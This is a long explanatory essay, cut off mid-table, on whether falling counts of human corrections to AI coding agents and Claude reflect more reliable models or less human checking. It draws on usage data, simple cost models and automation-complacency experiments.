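# Does a fall in human corrections show that AI models are more reliable, or that people check less?

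## What a fall in human corrections can mean

People who work with AI systems correct some of the systems' mistakes, for example by rewriting a paragraph, refusing a proposed edit or stopping a program halfway through its task. Software often logs these corrections, so companies can count them, and some of the counts have been falling. AI companies sometimes take this as a sign that their models have become more reliable.

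Much of the data comes from software development. There the AI system is usually a *coding agent*, a program built on a language model that takes a request in plain language, then edits files and runs commands on its own. Suppose a team corrects its coding agent half as often as it did last year. The agent may well be making half as many mistakes. But the number of corrections could also have halved because the team stopped reading half of the agent's work, or because it still read everything but had become worse at spotting mistakes.

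For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 logged sessions between open-source developers and coding agents, and compared what the agents wrote with what the developers committed (saved into the project's history). In "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, developers kept 65.0% of the agent's lines. When developers and agents shared the writing, developers kept 55.9%. The agent's work in the vibe coding sessions may have been closer to what users wanted, or the gap may reflect what the paper calls "lower user scrutiny", but the data cannot show which.

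### The arithmetic

Call each thing the system hands over (an edit, a command, an answer) an output. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong, whether or not anyone notices. The *inspection rate* is the share of outputs that a person examines, and the *detection rate* is the share of errors in those inspected outputs that the person notices and acts on. Then:

corrections = outputs × error rate × inspection rate × detection rate

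Every other error stays in the work. These are the *escaped errors*:

escaped errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − inspection rate × detection rate)

This simplifies a little. It assumes that people inspect wrong outputs as often as right ones and correct only the wrong ones, but users also reject good work because they have changed their minds.

Suppose the team's agent produced 1,000 outputs last year, of which 20% were wrong. The team inspected 90% of the outputs and noticed 70% of the errors in them, so it made 126 corrections and left 74 errors uncorrected. This year it made 63 corrections on the same number of outputs.

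| What changed | Error rate | Inspection rate | Detection rate | Corrections | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 20% | 90% | 70% | 126 | 74 |
| The agent errs half as often | 10% | 90% | 70% | 63 | 37 |
| The team inspects half as much | 20% | 45% | 70% | 63 | 137 |
| The team notices half as many errors | 20% | 90% | 35% | 63 | 137 |

So the same 63 corrections go with either half as many escaped errors as last year or nearly twice as many.

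A mixture is more likely than any of these pure cases, and it can leave more errors in the finished software even when the agent has improved and corrections have halved. The errors that escape are all the agent's errors minus the corrected ones. With 63 corrections, fewer errors escape than last year only if the agent made fewer than 137 in total, an error rate below 13.7%. If the agent improved from an error rate of 20% to 15%, it made 150 errors. The team fixed 63 of them and 87 got through, compared with 74 last year.

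The number of escaped errors also depends on volume. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a theoretical paper on the limits of human review, gives the example of an agency that approves applications. If AI triples the number of applications while better screening halves the agency's error rate, harmful approvals rise by half. Similarly, if the team's agent produced 3,000 outputs with a 10% error rate, and people checked them to last year's standard, corrections per output would fall by half but escaped errors would rise from 74 to 111.

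Usage logs normally give a company the first of the two products, corrections, but not the second. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the manager's dashboard includes the rate at which users accept suggested edits and the number of lines they have accepted. The line count does not track later deletions. A manager cannot work out an error rate or an inspection rate from these figures.

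Even the count of acceptances needs care. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page describes a more detailed log that Claude Code can export, which labels each "accept" or "reject" with the source of the decision. The label "config" means that the software decided automatically, for instance because the user had earlier chosen "don't ask again". An analyst who ignores the labels will count automatic acceptances as human approvals. Until version 2.1.216, the log also recorded certain failed permission requests as rejections by the user, but it now records them as "config". For a team that routes approvals through its own software, an upgrade could therefore lower the number of user rejections even if nobody worked differently.

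### Why people check less as systems improve

The table changes one factor at a time, but the error rate affects how much people check. When a system errs less often, a person gains less by checking any one output, so a sensible person will check less.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models this. A draft from an AI system contains a defect with probability q. Finding a defect takes κ minutes of checking on average, and a worker who checks for V minutes finds it with probability 1 − e^(−V/κ). This probability replaces the product of inspection rate and detection rate in the formula above. Repairing a defect takes R minutes, and if the worker misses it, somebody loses c minutes later.

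The worker should check until one more minute of checking would save less than a minute of later trouble. That point comes when the chance that the draft still contains a defect has dropped to κ/(c − R). This threshold does not depend on the error rate q, so for a worker who knows the true rate, the share of finished drafts that still contain a defect is the same with a good system as with a bad one. The better system saves time instead. The worker stops checking altogether only when q itself drops below the threshold, and from then on every error goes uncorrected.

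Lijo's illustration assumes that a defect takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to clean up after if it escapes, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. If the team's agent has an error rate of 20%, the ideal worker in this model spends about 16 minutes checking each draft and corrects about 19% of drafts. If the error rate falls to 10%, the worker spends about 12 minutes and corrects about 9%. The agent has improved, people check less and corrections have halved, but the finished work is exactly as reliable as before. This exact match depends on Lijo's assumptions that each draft has at most one defect and that detection follows a particular curve, and with other curves the escape rate changes. Even so, a drop in checking is not by itself evidence of carelessness.

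Checking less becomes a problem when people believe the system is better than it is. In the same illustration, a worker who thinks the error rate is 2% when it is 20% saves about 12 minutes a draft but lets ten times as many defects through. Once the later clean-up is counted, the worker's organisation loses 33.5 minutes per draft. Lijo also imagines two analysts who get the same AI-written brief. One checks it against the source documents, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. A log of corrections would show none for the second analyst, even though both wrong figures are still in the brief.

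Lijo tested the idea on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written briefs. When told that the drafting model erred ten times less often than it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs. When told the true error rate, it passed none. The reviewer was a language model with the costs written into its instructions, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how people behave.

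The second analyst lacks what researchers who study human operators call *trust calibration*, a close match between a person's reliance on a system and the system's actual reliability. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, call the two kinds of mismatch overtrust and distrust. One of their examples of overtrust is the cruise ship Royal Majesty. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours without correcting the system, until the ship ran aground.

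Lee and See also describe *resolution*, meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between more and less capable automation. A developer who can tell a routine edit from a risky one may skip most of the routine ones, so the inspection rate could fall a long way with few extra escaped errors. The formula's assumption that every edit is equally likely to be inspected doesn't hold in this case.

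*Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. *Automation bias* means following a machine's suggestion instead of searching for evidence oneself. Roughly, complacency lowers the inspection rate and automation bias lowers the detection rate, since a biased checker looks at the output but accepts it without seeking other evidence. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments, many of them from aviation, and concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, that experts show it as well as beginners, and that simple practice does not cure it.

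The detection rate can also fall when people are trying hard. Human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, as *Flow-by-Flow* points out, so the errors that remain in a more accurate system are harder to catch. Experienced developers who oversee coding agents also take shortcuts, though they would probably say that they had inspected the work. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), they treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its unit tests, which are small automatic checks of individual pieces of a program.

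Corrections may also fall because reviewers lose the skill to spot problems. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and writes none. The lawyer might lose the ability to notice what a contract leaves out. This is plausible, though the article supports it more with argument than with measurement.

### Explanations outside the formula

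Everything so far treats this year's outputs as comparable with last year's, and often they are not.

Corrections may fall because the work has become easier. A team that used its agent for difficult repairs last year and for routine additions this year will see fewer errors from an identical model. Some types of request also produce less to correct. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific request was for help understanding existing code, at 18.2% of prompts, compared with 12.1% for writing new code. A shift towards questions about existing code would leave fewer edits to reject.

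Human corrections may fall because the users have changed. New users may be less expert or less fussy than the early ones, or may work on projects where mistakes matter less. The share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% in an earlier release of the SWE-chat data, with about 6,000 sessions, to 59% in the current release. Better models may explain part of that rise. But the collection also tripled in size, and the share of vibe coding sessions, in which people keep more of what the agent writes, went from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months.

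Corrections may also fall because the product's defaults changed. Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file write and every shell command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several subscription plans start in a mode where an automatic check, called a classifier, screens each action instead. The classifier blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment, and the product goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Rejections per session would drop as soon as the new default took effect, even with the same model and equally attentive users, because users can't reject requests they never see.

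Finally, recorded corrections can fall because people make them where nobody counts them. A developer who dislikes an edit may say nothing and start a new session with a better prompt, fix the code by hand, leave it to an AI reviewer, or repair it a month later when a customer complains. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and counted a failure only when the developer objected in the conversation. The paper states that its data exclude silent rejections and direct edits to the code. The rate of visible failures fell over the period studied, which better agents would cause, but so would developers fixing more of the code by hand.

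In professional software teams, corrections often move into *code review*, where one or more colleagues read a proposed change, called a *pull request*, and comment on it before it joins the main version of the code. A developer who knows that a colleague will read the pull request has less reason to correct the agent beforehand. The session log then contains fewer corrections, and the review log may contain more. But if the colleague assumes that the developer has already checked the agent's work, the review log will not contain more corrections.

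### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Researchers need data from outside the correction log to tell these explanations apart. They can plant known errors and count how many the checker catches, or have someone independently re-check a sample of finished work. Lijo wants that re-check done blind, on work produced with and without AI. Researchers can also measure inspection directly, through reading times or written comments, and follow the work for months to see what breaks. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, suggests something similar to planted errors in its *Human review* guidance, which lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information to test whether human reviewers' input is meaningful. It also expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides an AI decision, with the reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes comparing the override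 rate with the machine's measured error rate. An operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not reviewing it, even if the official procedure says otherwise.

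## The shrinking share of debugging in Claude conversations

Anthropic regularly publishes the Economic Index, a study of what people ask its Claude models to do. The September 2025 edition, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025), compared conversations from August 2025 with those from about eight months earlier. On Claude.ai, the company's chat website, debugging and error correction fell from 16.1% to 13.3% of conversations, while requests to create new code rose from 4.1% to 8.6%. Anthropic wrote that this "may suggest that models have become increasingly reliable", so that users spend less time fixing problems.

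In a debugging conversation, someone brings broken code and asks for help. The share of these conversations is an odd stand-in for the correction rate, because the broken code may not be Claude's. It could be a student's homework or an old program at someone's office. If people write less code by hand, they have fewer bugs of their own to bring, regardless of how good Claude's code is.

The measure also misses many repairs of Claude's own mistakes. Suppose a user asks for a new program, finds that it doesn't run and spends an hour getting Claude to fix it. That exchange may count as one conversation about creating code. Anthropic has a more direct measure for its coding agent, the number of times a user steps in per session. Anthropic says this number fell from 5.4 to 3.3 among its own staff between August and December 2025.

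### How Anthropic counts debugging

Anthropic starts with a random sample of conversations, a million of them for August 2025. To protect users' privacy, a Claude model, not a researcher, reads each conversation and answers a fixed list of questions about it, as Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes. For the Economic Index, the model matches each conversation to a task in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. Software then counts the conversations under each task.

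The method has known weaknesses. The results depend on how researchers word the questions, and Anthropic acknowledges that errors are hard to catch when nobody can look at the conversations. The model will also answer when it has little evidence. In Anthropic's example, Claude is asked about each user's attitude to running, and might infer from a request for book recommendations that someone prefers sitting down and so dislikes running. Coding conversations often mix fixing code with writing new code, so many of them are hard to classify.

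O*NET has no single entry for debugging, so Appel and colleagues added up the shares of seven entries, picked from those whose share had changed by at least 0.2 percentage points.

| O*NET task (shortened) | Earlier share | August 2025 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify existing software to correct errors, first variant | 2.5% | 3.8% | +1.3 |
| Modify existing software to correct errors, second variant | 4.8% | 2.7% | −2.1 |
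| Correct errors by making changes | 3.0% | 2.1% | −0.9 |
| Perform initial debugging | 2.0% | 0.9% | −1.1 |
| Troubleshoot hardware or software problems | 1.6% | 2.5% | +0.9 |
| Review printouts to locate code problems | 1.3% | 0.9% | −0.4 |
| Find the source of web page or server problems | 0.9% | 0.4% | −0.5 |
| Total | 16.1% | 13.3% | −2.8 |

Two of the seven went up. The first two rows are more worrying, because they are variants of the same task, yet one rose by 1.3 points and the other fell by 2.1. It is hard to think of a change in users' behaviour that would cause this. More likely, the model sorted similar conversations differently the second time. If it can shift a point or two between near-duplicates, a total fall of 2.8 points is not very large.

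The rise in new code may also reflect a change in how the model classified conversations. Of the 4.5-point rise, 3.4 points came from a single entry, "write new programs or modify existing programs", and modifying a program can mean repairing it. If the model began to put borderline conversations under this entry instead of under error correction, the share of debugging would fall and the share of new code would rise even if users' behavior stayed the same.

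Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to sort the conversations in the spring and Claude Sonnet 4 in August. It describes re-running the August data with the older model to check a different measure, but describes no such check for debugging.

### Shares and numbers

Even if the share is measured perfectly, it can fall while the number of debugging conversations rises. If the total number of conversations grew by more than 21% over those eight months, people brought more debugging to Claude in August than they had in the winter. The report gives shares without totals, but it describes a broadening base of consumers, so the total could easily have grown by more than that.

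The growth that pushed debugging's share down came from within programming. Computer and mathematical tasks, most of them to do with code, made up 37.2% of conversations in January and 36.9% in August. Debugging therefore fell from about 43% of that category to about 36%. If the conversations were sorted correctly, people changed how they used Claude for code. They may have needed fewer repairs, or they may have started more projects, perhaps because the models could now build things that were not worth asking for before. That added ability would also be an improvement in the models, but it wouldn't show that a given piece of Claude's code contained fewer mistakes.

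### Directive conversations

The September report had a second figure that looks like a fall in corrections. The share of *directive* conversations rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. Anthropic calls a conversation directive when the user hands over a task, such as "Translate this paragraph into French", and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth.

Anthropic offered several explanations. Better models may get things right on the first try, so users have less to follow up on. Users may have grown more confident about delegating whole tasks. The mix of users may also have changed.

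Anthropic tested two other explanations. The first was the new sorting model, but when Anthropic re-ran the August conversations with the old one, directive use had still risen significantly. The second was the mix of tasks, since people might have brought more jobs like translating a paragraph. Anthropic ruled that out as the cause because the rise appeared across a wide range of occupations. Both checks make it more likely that people really did follow up less often, but they can't show whether people had less to follow up on.

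The directive share then fell to 32% in the next edition, which Anthropic (2026) published in January with data from November 2025. If fewer follow-ups in August had meant better models, the increase by November should have meant worse ones, but Anthropic did not conclude that. It pointed instead to new product features, such as file creation and memory that persists between conversations, which may encourage people to work with Claude step by step. It also said that the August spike had overstated how fast people were moving towards delegation.

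Some of the spike may have come from changes in how the conversations were sorted. *Automation*, Anthropic's wider category, combines directive conversations with those in which the user hands over a task but gives feedback along the way. In September, the new sorting model had put 49% of the August conversations in this category, and the old one had put 45% there. In the January report, automation fell from 49% to 45%. This apparent change over three months was the same size as the difference between the two models' results on identical conversations. Anthropic had also switched sorting models again, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. As Anthropic noted, such switches tend to have modest effects, but the changes in the series are also modest.

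The March 2026 edition adds a reason to doubt that delegation shows well-earned trust. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users were much less likely to use directive delegation and more likely to go back and forth with Claude, although Anthropic had earlier guessed that experienced users would automate more. Claude rated their conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often, or 3 to 4 points more often in like-for-like comparisons.

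The long-standing users may differ in other ways, since people who got poor results have probably left. Still, an influx of beginners could raise the directive share on its own. (It didn't visibly do so in February 2026, when sign-ups increased and the collaborative share edged up.)

The mix of conversations was changing quickly by then. Between November and February, personal use rose from 35% to 42% of Claude.ai conversations and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, while coding kept moving to Claude Code. In June, Anthropic (2026) replaced its seven-day samples with continuous sampling and changed how it processes the data, so later figures are hard to compare with earlier ones.

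### Debugging in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and classified the session as one of nine kinds of work. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%.

This fall is much larger than the one on Claude.ai, and the measurement is better in one respect, because Anthropic used the same sorting model for the whole period. Anthropic also checked the labels against automatic records of code changes, which confirmed changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying code. But repairs and new features both change code, so this check can't distinguish between them.

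New code had replaced repairs in the chat data, but in Claude Code other kinds of work replaced them. Operating software, which includes deploying, configuring and monitoring it, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions. Writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to about 20%. These gains exceed the drop in fixing, so the combined share of everything else, including building new code, shrank slightly.

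Among sessions that weren't for operating, writing or data analysis, fixing fell from about 43% to about 32%. If it had stayed at 43%, it would have made up about 26% of all sessions in April. So roughly half of the fall in its overall share, from 33% to 19%, comes from people using Claude Code for other things, and the other half comes from fixing becoming less common relative to the remaining coding and planning work.

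The number of fixing sessions may well have risen. It would have if total sessions grew by more than 74% over the period, and Anthropic has reported that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February alone. Some debugging may also have moved into sessions in which another program runs Claude Code automatically, which the study excludes. Anthropic says such use makes up a substantial share of activity.

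Better agents could account for the rest of the decline. They may write fewer bugs, or they may write as many as before but catch more of them by running the code and repairing failures before the user looks. A session like that counts as building. Anthropic also estimated what each session's work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and the average value of fixing sessions rose by about 32%. This is consistent with small bugs no longer needing a session of their own, but also with users no longer bothering about them.

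### Did more sessions succeed?

If users were just letting more bugs through, success should not have improved, so Anthropic's success measures can help test that explanation. *Judged success* is a Claude model's assessment, based on the transcript, of whether the person achieved their goal. *Verified success* also requires at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matches the work or the user saying that it worked.

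Among sessions that produced code, 34% of those by people in software occupations reached verified success, compared with 29% of those by everyone else. Both rates rose over the seven months, as one would expect if the agent had improved. Anthropic's article doesn't give the size of the increase, but this is still the best evidence for the reliability explanation in any of these usage reports.

Verified success is weaker evidence than its name suggests. A developer who commits Claude's code without reading it leaves the same evidence as one who has read every line, and an easily pleased user will say that it worked. Less checking could therefore raise the rate of verified success. Passing tests are better evidence because they don't depend on the user's attention, though they only cover what somebody thought to test. The article doesn't separate sessions with passing tests from sessions where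 the user only committed the code. Anthropic also says it cannot see whether people went on to use the code or threw it away.

The same study gives some reason not to treat corrections as a sign of failure. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task, partly by whether the user tended to correct Claude or the other way round. Sessions by novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher, holding the type of work, its estimated value and the month constant. The link may be partly an artifact of drawing the ratings and the outcomes from the same transcripts, but it makes sense that people who know enough to object get better results.

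Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19% of novices' sessions ended in failure with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A user who gives up makes no further corrections, so corrections per session could also fall if Claude Code attracts more novices.

### Checking finished work

None of these figures measures whether users examine Claude's output, but the *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) comes closer. Anthropic used a Claude model to search 9,830 Claude.ai conversations from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours that the company associates with using AI well, such as checking facts. It then compared the 1,209 conversations in which Claude produced an *artifact* (a finished item such as an app, a document or a piece of code) with the 8,621 in which it didn't.

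| Behaviour of the user | Difference when Claude produced an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifies the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifies a format | +14.5 points |
| Gives examples | +13.4 points |
| Refines the work over several exchanges | +9.7 points |
| Questions Claude's reasoning | −3.1 points |
| Checks facts | −3.7 points |
| Identifies missing context | −5.2 points |

People who wanted a finished product gave more instructions and asked for more revisions, but they were less likely to question the content. Counting follow-up requests would therefore make them look like the more careful group. For example, a user can repeatedly ask for a bigger font or a different chart without checking the numbers in the chart.

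Anthropic suggests that polished work may look as if it needs no checking. The tasks may also differ, since factual precision matters less in designing a screen layout than in writing a legal analysis. And users may check the work where Anthropic can't see it, by running the code, trying out the app or showing a draft to a colleague. According to Anthropic, Stanford researchers who used its tool to study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026 found that people usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim. It is hard to adapt something without looking at it, so this finding gives some support to the idea that users are checking out of Anthropic's sight.

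The index compares two kinds of conversation in a single week, so it can't show that people check less than they used to. It does suggest how visible checking could fall without anyone becoming careless. As people move from asking Claude questions to asking it for finished products, more of their conversations will be the kind in which users rarely voice doubts.

The sample also includes only conversations with several exchanges, so it leaves out users who ask once, take the result and leave, which is the purest form of the directive pattern. Those users may have tested the result thoroughly elsewhere. Running a program is a good way to find crashes but a poor way to notice that Claude lacked an important requirement, and missing context showed the largest drop in the index.

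## Flight-simulator experiments on monitoring reliable machines

Usage data like Anthropic's don't show how often the machine was wrong or how often people checked. In a laboratory, researchers can decide when the machine fails and count how many failures people catch. Psychologists did this with simulated cockpits in the early 1990s.

### The cockpit experiment

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a PC flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) gives a fuller account of what appears to be the main experiment, which involved 24 adults.

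Each person had three jobs at once. They kept a drifting target centred with a joystick, held two fuel tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, and watched four gauges. They always did the first two jobs by hand, but a computer helped with the gauges. Sixteen times in every ten-minute block, a gauge's pointer drifted away from its normal position. Usually the computer detected the fault, showed a red light and fixed it within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on. The person then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

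For some people, the computer's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in every block for half of them and 9 for the other half. For everyone else, the computer alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. In both the constant and the variable group, it therefore left an average of 4.5 faults per block to the person.

In the first block, the two groups caught similar shares of the faults that the automation missed. The variable group's detection rate then rose, passing 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The averages usually quoted from the experiment are 82% for the variable group and 33% for the constant group.

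The computer left each person about 45 faults to catch over the ten blocks it ran. At those rates, someone in the variable group stepped in about 37 times and someone in the constant group about 15 times. An analyst who saw only the interventions might conclude that the constant group had a much better computer, even though both computers failed equally often.

In one part of the experiment, fewer interventions did mean a better machine. People in the constant group caught about the same share of failures whether their computer missed two faults per block or seven, so those with the better computer stepped in less because they had fewer failures to catch.

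This second result limits what we can conclude from the experiment about AI models that become more reliable. People watched less closely when the machine's reliability was steady, but its level of reliability made no significant difference. The researchers had expected steadiness to matter because people tend to form a view of a device when they first use it and hold on to it if the device keeps behaving the same way. But the two levels of reliability tested, 56% and 87.5%, are both poor by the standards of most machines. The experiment also had so few participants that it could easily have missed a modest effect of level.

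The researchers ruled out several other explanations. Both groups had caught most faults when they watched the gauges without the computer's help. They responded equally fast and did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the variable group had not neglected those tasks to watch the gauges.

When people had only the gauges to watch, they caught nearly all the failures, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was constant. The failures were therefore easy to see for anyone looking. This suggests that the constant group missed failures because they seldom checked the gauges, though the researchers counted key presses and did not record where people looked.

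For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring, which left all 16 faults per block to the person. The constant group improved but did not catch up with the variable group.

People in the experiment had little reason to worry about missing a fault. The researchers had told them to concentrate on tracking and fuel, though they had also warned that the computer was not completely reliable. A fault that nobody noticed corrected itself after ten seconds, so people had no easy way to learn how many they had missed. Many users of coding agents are in a similar position, since an error they miss may surface months later for someone else.

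### Bainbridge's ironies

Ten years earlier, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation would produce this sort of trouble. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where operators increasingly watched automatic controls instead of running the process themselves. Engineers install these controls because they do the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that they are doing it properly. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and weighs them faster, the operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. Paying closer attention doesn't remove this limit on the detection rate.

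Bainbridge cited studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She also expected that operators would not monitor a control system effectively once it had worked acceptably for a long time. The good results from people who only had gauges to watch don't contradict this, because those people had something to catch every few minutes, while someone supervising a very reliable system may wait days.

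Bainbridge doubted several obvious remedies. Operators who are made to write down readings can do so without noticing what the numbers are. Adding an alarm means that somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) found a similar problem in an air traffic control simulation. Participants had a simple aid that highlighted aircraft and a more advanced one. They were worse at noticing that the advanced aid had failed when the highlighting failed too, apparently because they relied on the highlighting to decide where to look. A developer who reads only the code that fails an automatic test takes a similar risk.

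Another remedy is to make the machine fail on purpose so that people have more errors to find. Bainbridge thought this would be a mistake, because operators would stop trusting the system. Researchers who plant errors to measure how much people check must therefore limit the number, since too many would change how people treat the system.

She also thought that operators who only monitor would lose the skills they need to take over, so the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training.

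Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found that experts become complacent too, and that practice alone does not overcome this. It also found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it. A company therefore can't assume that its developers check properly just because they are senior or have been told to be careful.

### How closely trust follows reliability

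Lee and See's 2004 account of trust helps to separate good reasons for checking less from bad ones. A fall in checking brings people's trust closer to a system's actual reliability if they used to trust it too little, but leads to overtrust if their trust was already about right.

Distrust of automation can cause problems. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She also described a study in which a computer aid made results worse, because operators still made every decision themselves and then had to check the computer as well. Such distrust is still common. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, possibly because they expect perfection and then overreact to its mistakes.

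Besides resolution, Lee and See describe the *specificity* of trust, which has two parts. Functional specificity means people trust each part of a system according to what that part can do. For example, a developer might trust an agent to write tests but not to change a database. Temporal specificity means trust changes when the system's capability changes. If an update made the agent worse, a developer whose trust had high temporal specificity would soon start checking its work more.

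People can only adjust in this way if they notice the change. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analysed an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started at either 75% or 90% reliability. Its reliability then fell by 5% or 10%, or not at all, without warning. When the loss was small or zero, people were less likely to report a failure if the aid had started at 90%.

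This seems odd, because a drop from 90% to 85% raises the number of errors by half and should be easier to spot than a drop from 75% to 70%, which raises it by only a fifth. But people may complain less about a better aid whether or not it has changed, and their reports also rose more steeply with the size of the loss when the aid had started at 90%. The result is therefore weak evidence that good systems make people insensitive to change.

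*How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (2024) suggests that operators with a heavy workload may stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their earlier judgement of it. That would fit the cockpit results, though the researchers had studied people with only one task.

### When fewer checks are sensible

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the way psychologists used the word "complacency". A person with three tasks can't watch the gauges all the time, so even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a fault appears. A missed fault therefore does not prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look at the gauges and then show that real operators look less often.

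*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a multi-task flight simulation and compares it with earlier data on how people behaved. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently, but they became more efficient over time. This is hard to reconcile with complacency, which should grow as people get used to a machine.

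For the simpler case of deciding whether to check an output at all, the ideal is easy to derive. Suppose an output is wrong with probability *e*, a check finds an existing error with probability *d*, and an error that escapes costs *L* more than one that somebody fixes now. Without a check, the expected loss is *e* × *L*. With a check that costs *C*, it is *C* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is worth making when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

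*e* × *d* × *L* > *C*

People should check when error rate × detection rate × the extra time lost to a missed error is greater than the time checking takes. Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to check an edit, notices 70% of errors, and loses an extra 60 minutes to each error they miss.

| Situation | Error rate | Loss per escaped error | Expected saving from a check | Worth 5 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
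| Original agent | 20% | 60 min | 8.4 min | Yes |
| Ten times fewer errors | 2% | 60 min | 0.84 min | No |
| Ten times fewer errors, ten times the stakes | 2% | 600 min | 8.4 min | Yes |

With the better agent, the developer is right to stop checking ordinary edits. But if the team responds by giving the agent work where mistakes do ten times as much harm, checking is exactly as valuable as before.

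Most teams have a mixture of routine and high-stakes edits. Suppose 900 of 1,000 edits are routine and 100 are high-stakes, with the losses in the table. With the original agent, the developer should check all 1,000 edits, and would correct 140 errors and miss 60. With the better agent, the developer should check only the 100 high-stakes edits, and would correct between one and two errors while about 19 escape. The agent's errors fall tenfold and escaped errors fall about threefold, but corrections fall a hundredfold. The correction count therefore makes the agent's improvement look ten times larger than it is, even though the developer isn't careless.

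A better agent can leave more errors in the work. If all the edits are routine, checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of about 11.9%. With an agent that errs 12% of the time, the developer checks everything and 36 errors escape per 1,000 edits. If the rate improves to 11%, the developer stops checking and all 110 errors get through. The total time lost still falls slightly, because the developer saves 5,000 minutes of checking. This jump in errors comes from treating a check as all or nothing. It disappears in Lijo's model, where people can check for a little less time.

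The rule also depends on who loses the time. If the developer bears only a tenth of the 60-minute loss and colleagues or customers bear the rest, a check saves the developer at most 4.2 minutes, even if every edit is wrong, so a selfish developer would never check.

The rule also assumes that people know the error rate. Someone who stops checking no longer learns whether the agent has got worse, so it makes sense to keep checking some edits that don't seem worth checking. If the developer spot-checked 45 of the 900 routine edits, they would expect to find about six errors at an error rate of 20% but fewer than one at 2%. These checks would take less than four hours and probably reveal a return to the old rate.

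The rule is hard to apply to the cockpit experiment because missing a fault had no stated penalty, so Moray and Inagaki's objection is fair. But the variable group caught far more faults without doing measurably worse at its other tasks. If the extra checks interfered so little with those tasks, the constant group gained little by skipping them, except perhaps some rest.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

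In the flight-simulator experiments, how well people monitored the machine depended on whether its reliability was steady, not on how high it was. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (Dell'Acqua, 2022) tested the effect of quality more directly, using AI advice and people doing work close to their normal job. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to read 44 job applications each and decide which candidates to invite for an interview, based only on mathematical ability. He had built the applications from an international survey that included a maths test, so he knew which decisions were right. Recruiters received their usual hourly pay and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

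He randomly gave recruiters no AI, an AI that was right about 75% or about 85% of the time, or a practically perfect one. He told them how accurate their AI was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback after each decision, and the other 32 counted. After he excluded 19 people who failed an attention check, 5,184 decisions remained.

| Average result | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | p-value, 75% v. 85% AI |
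|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | below 0.01 |
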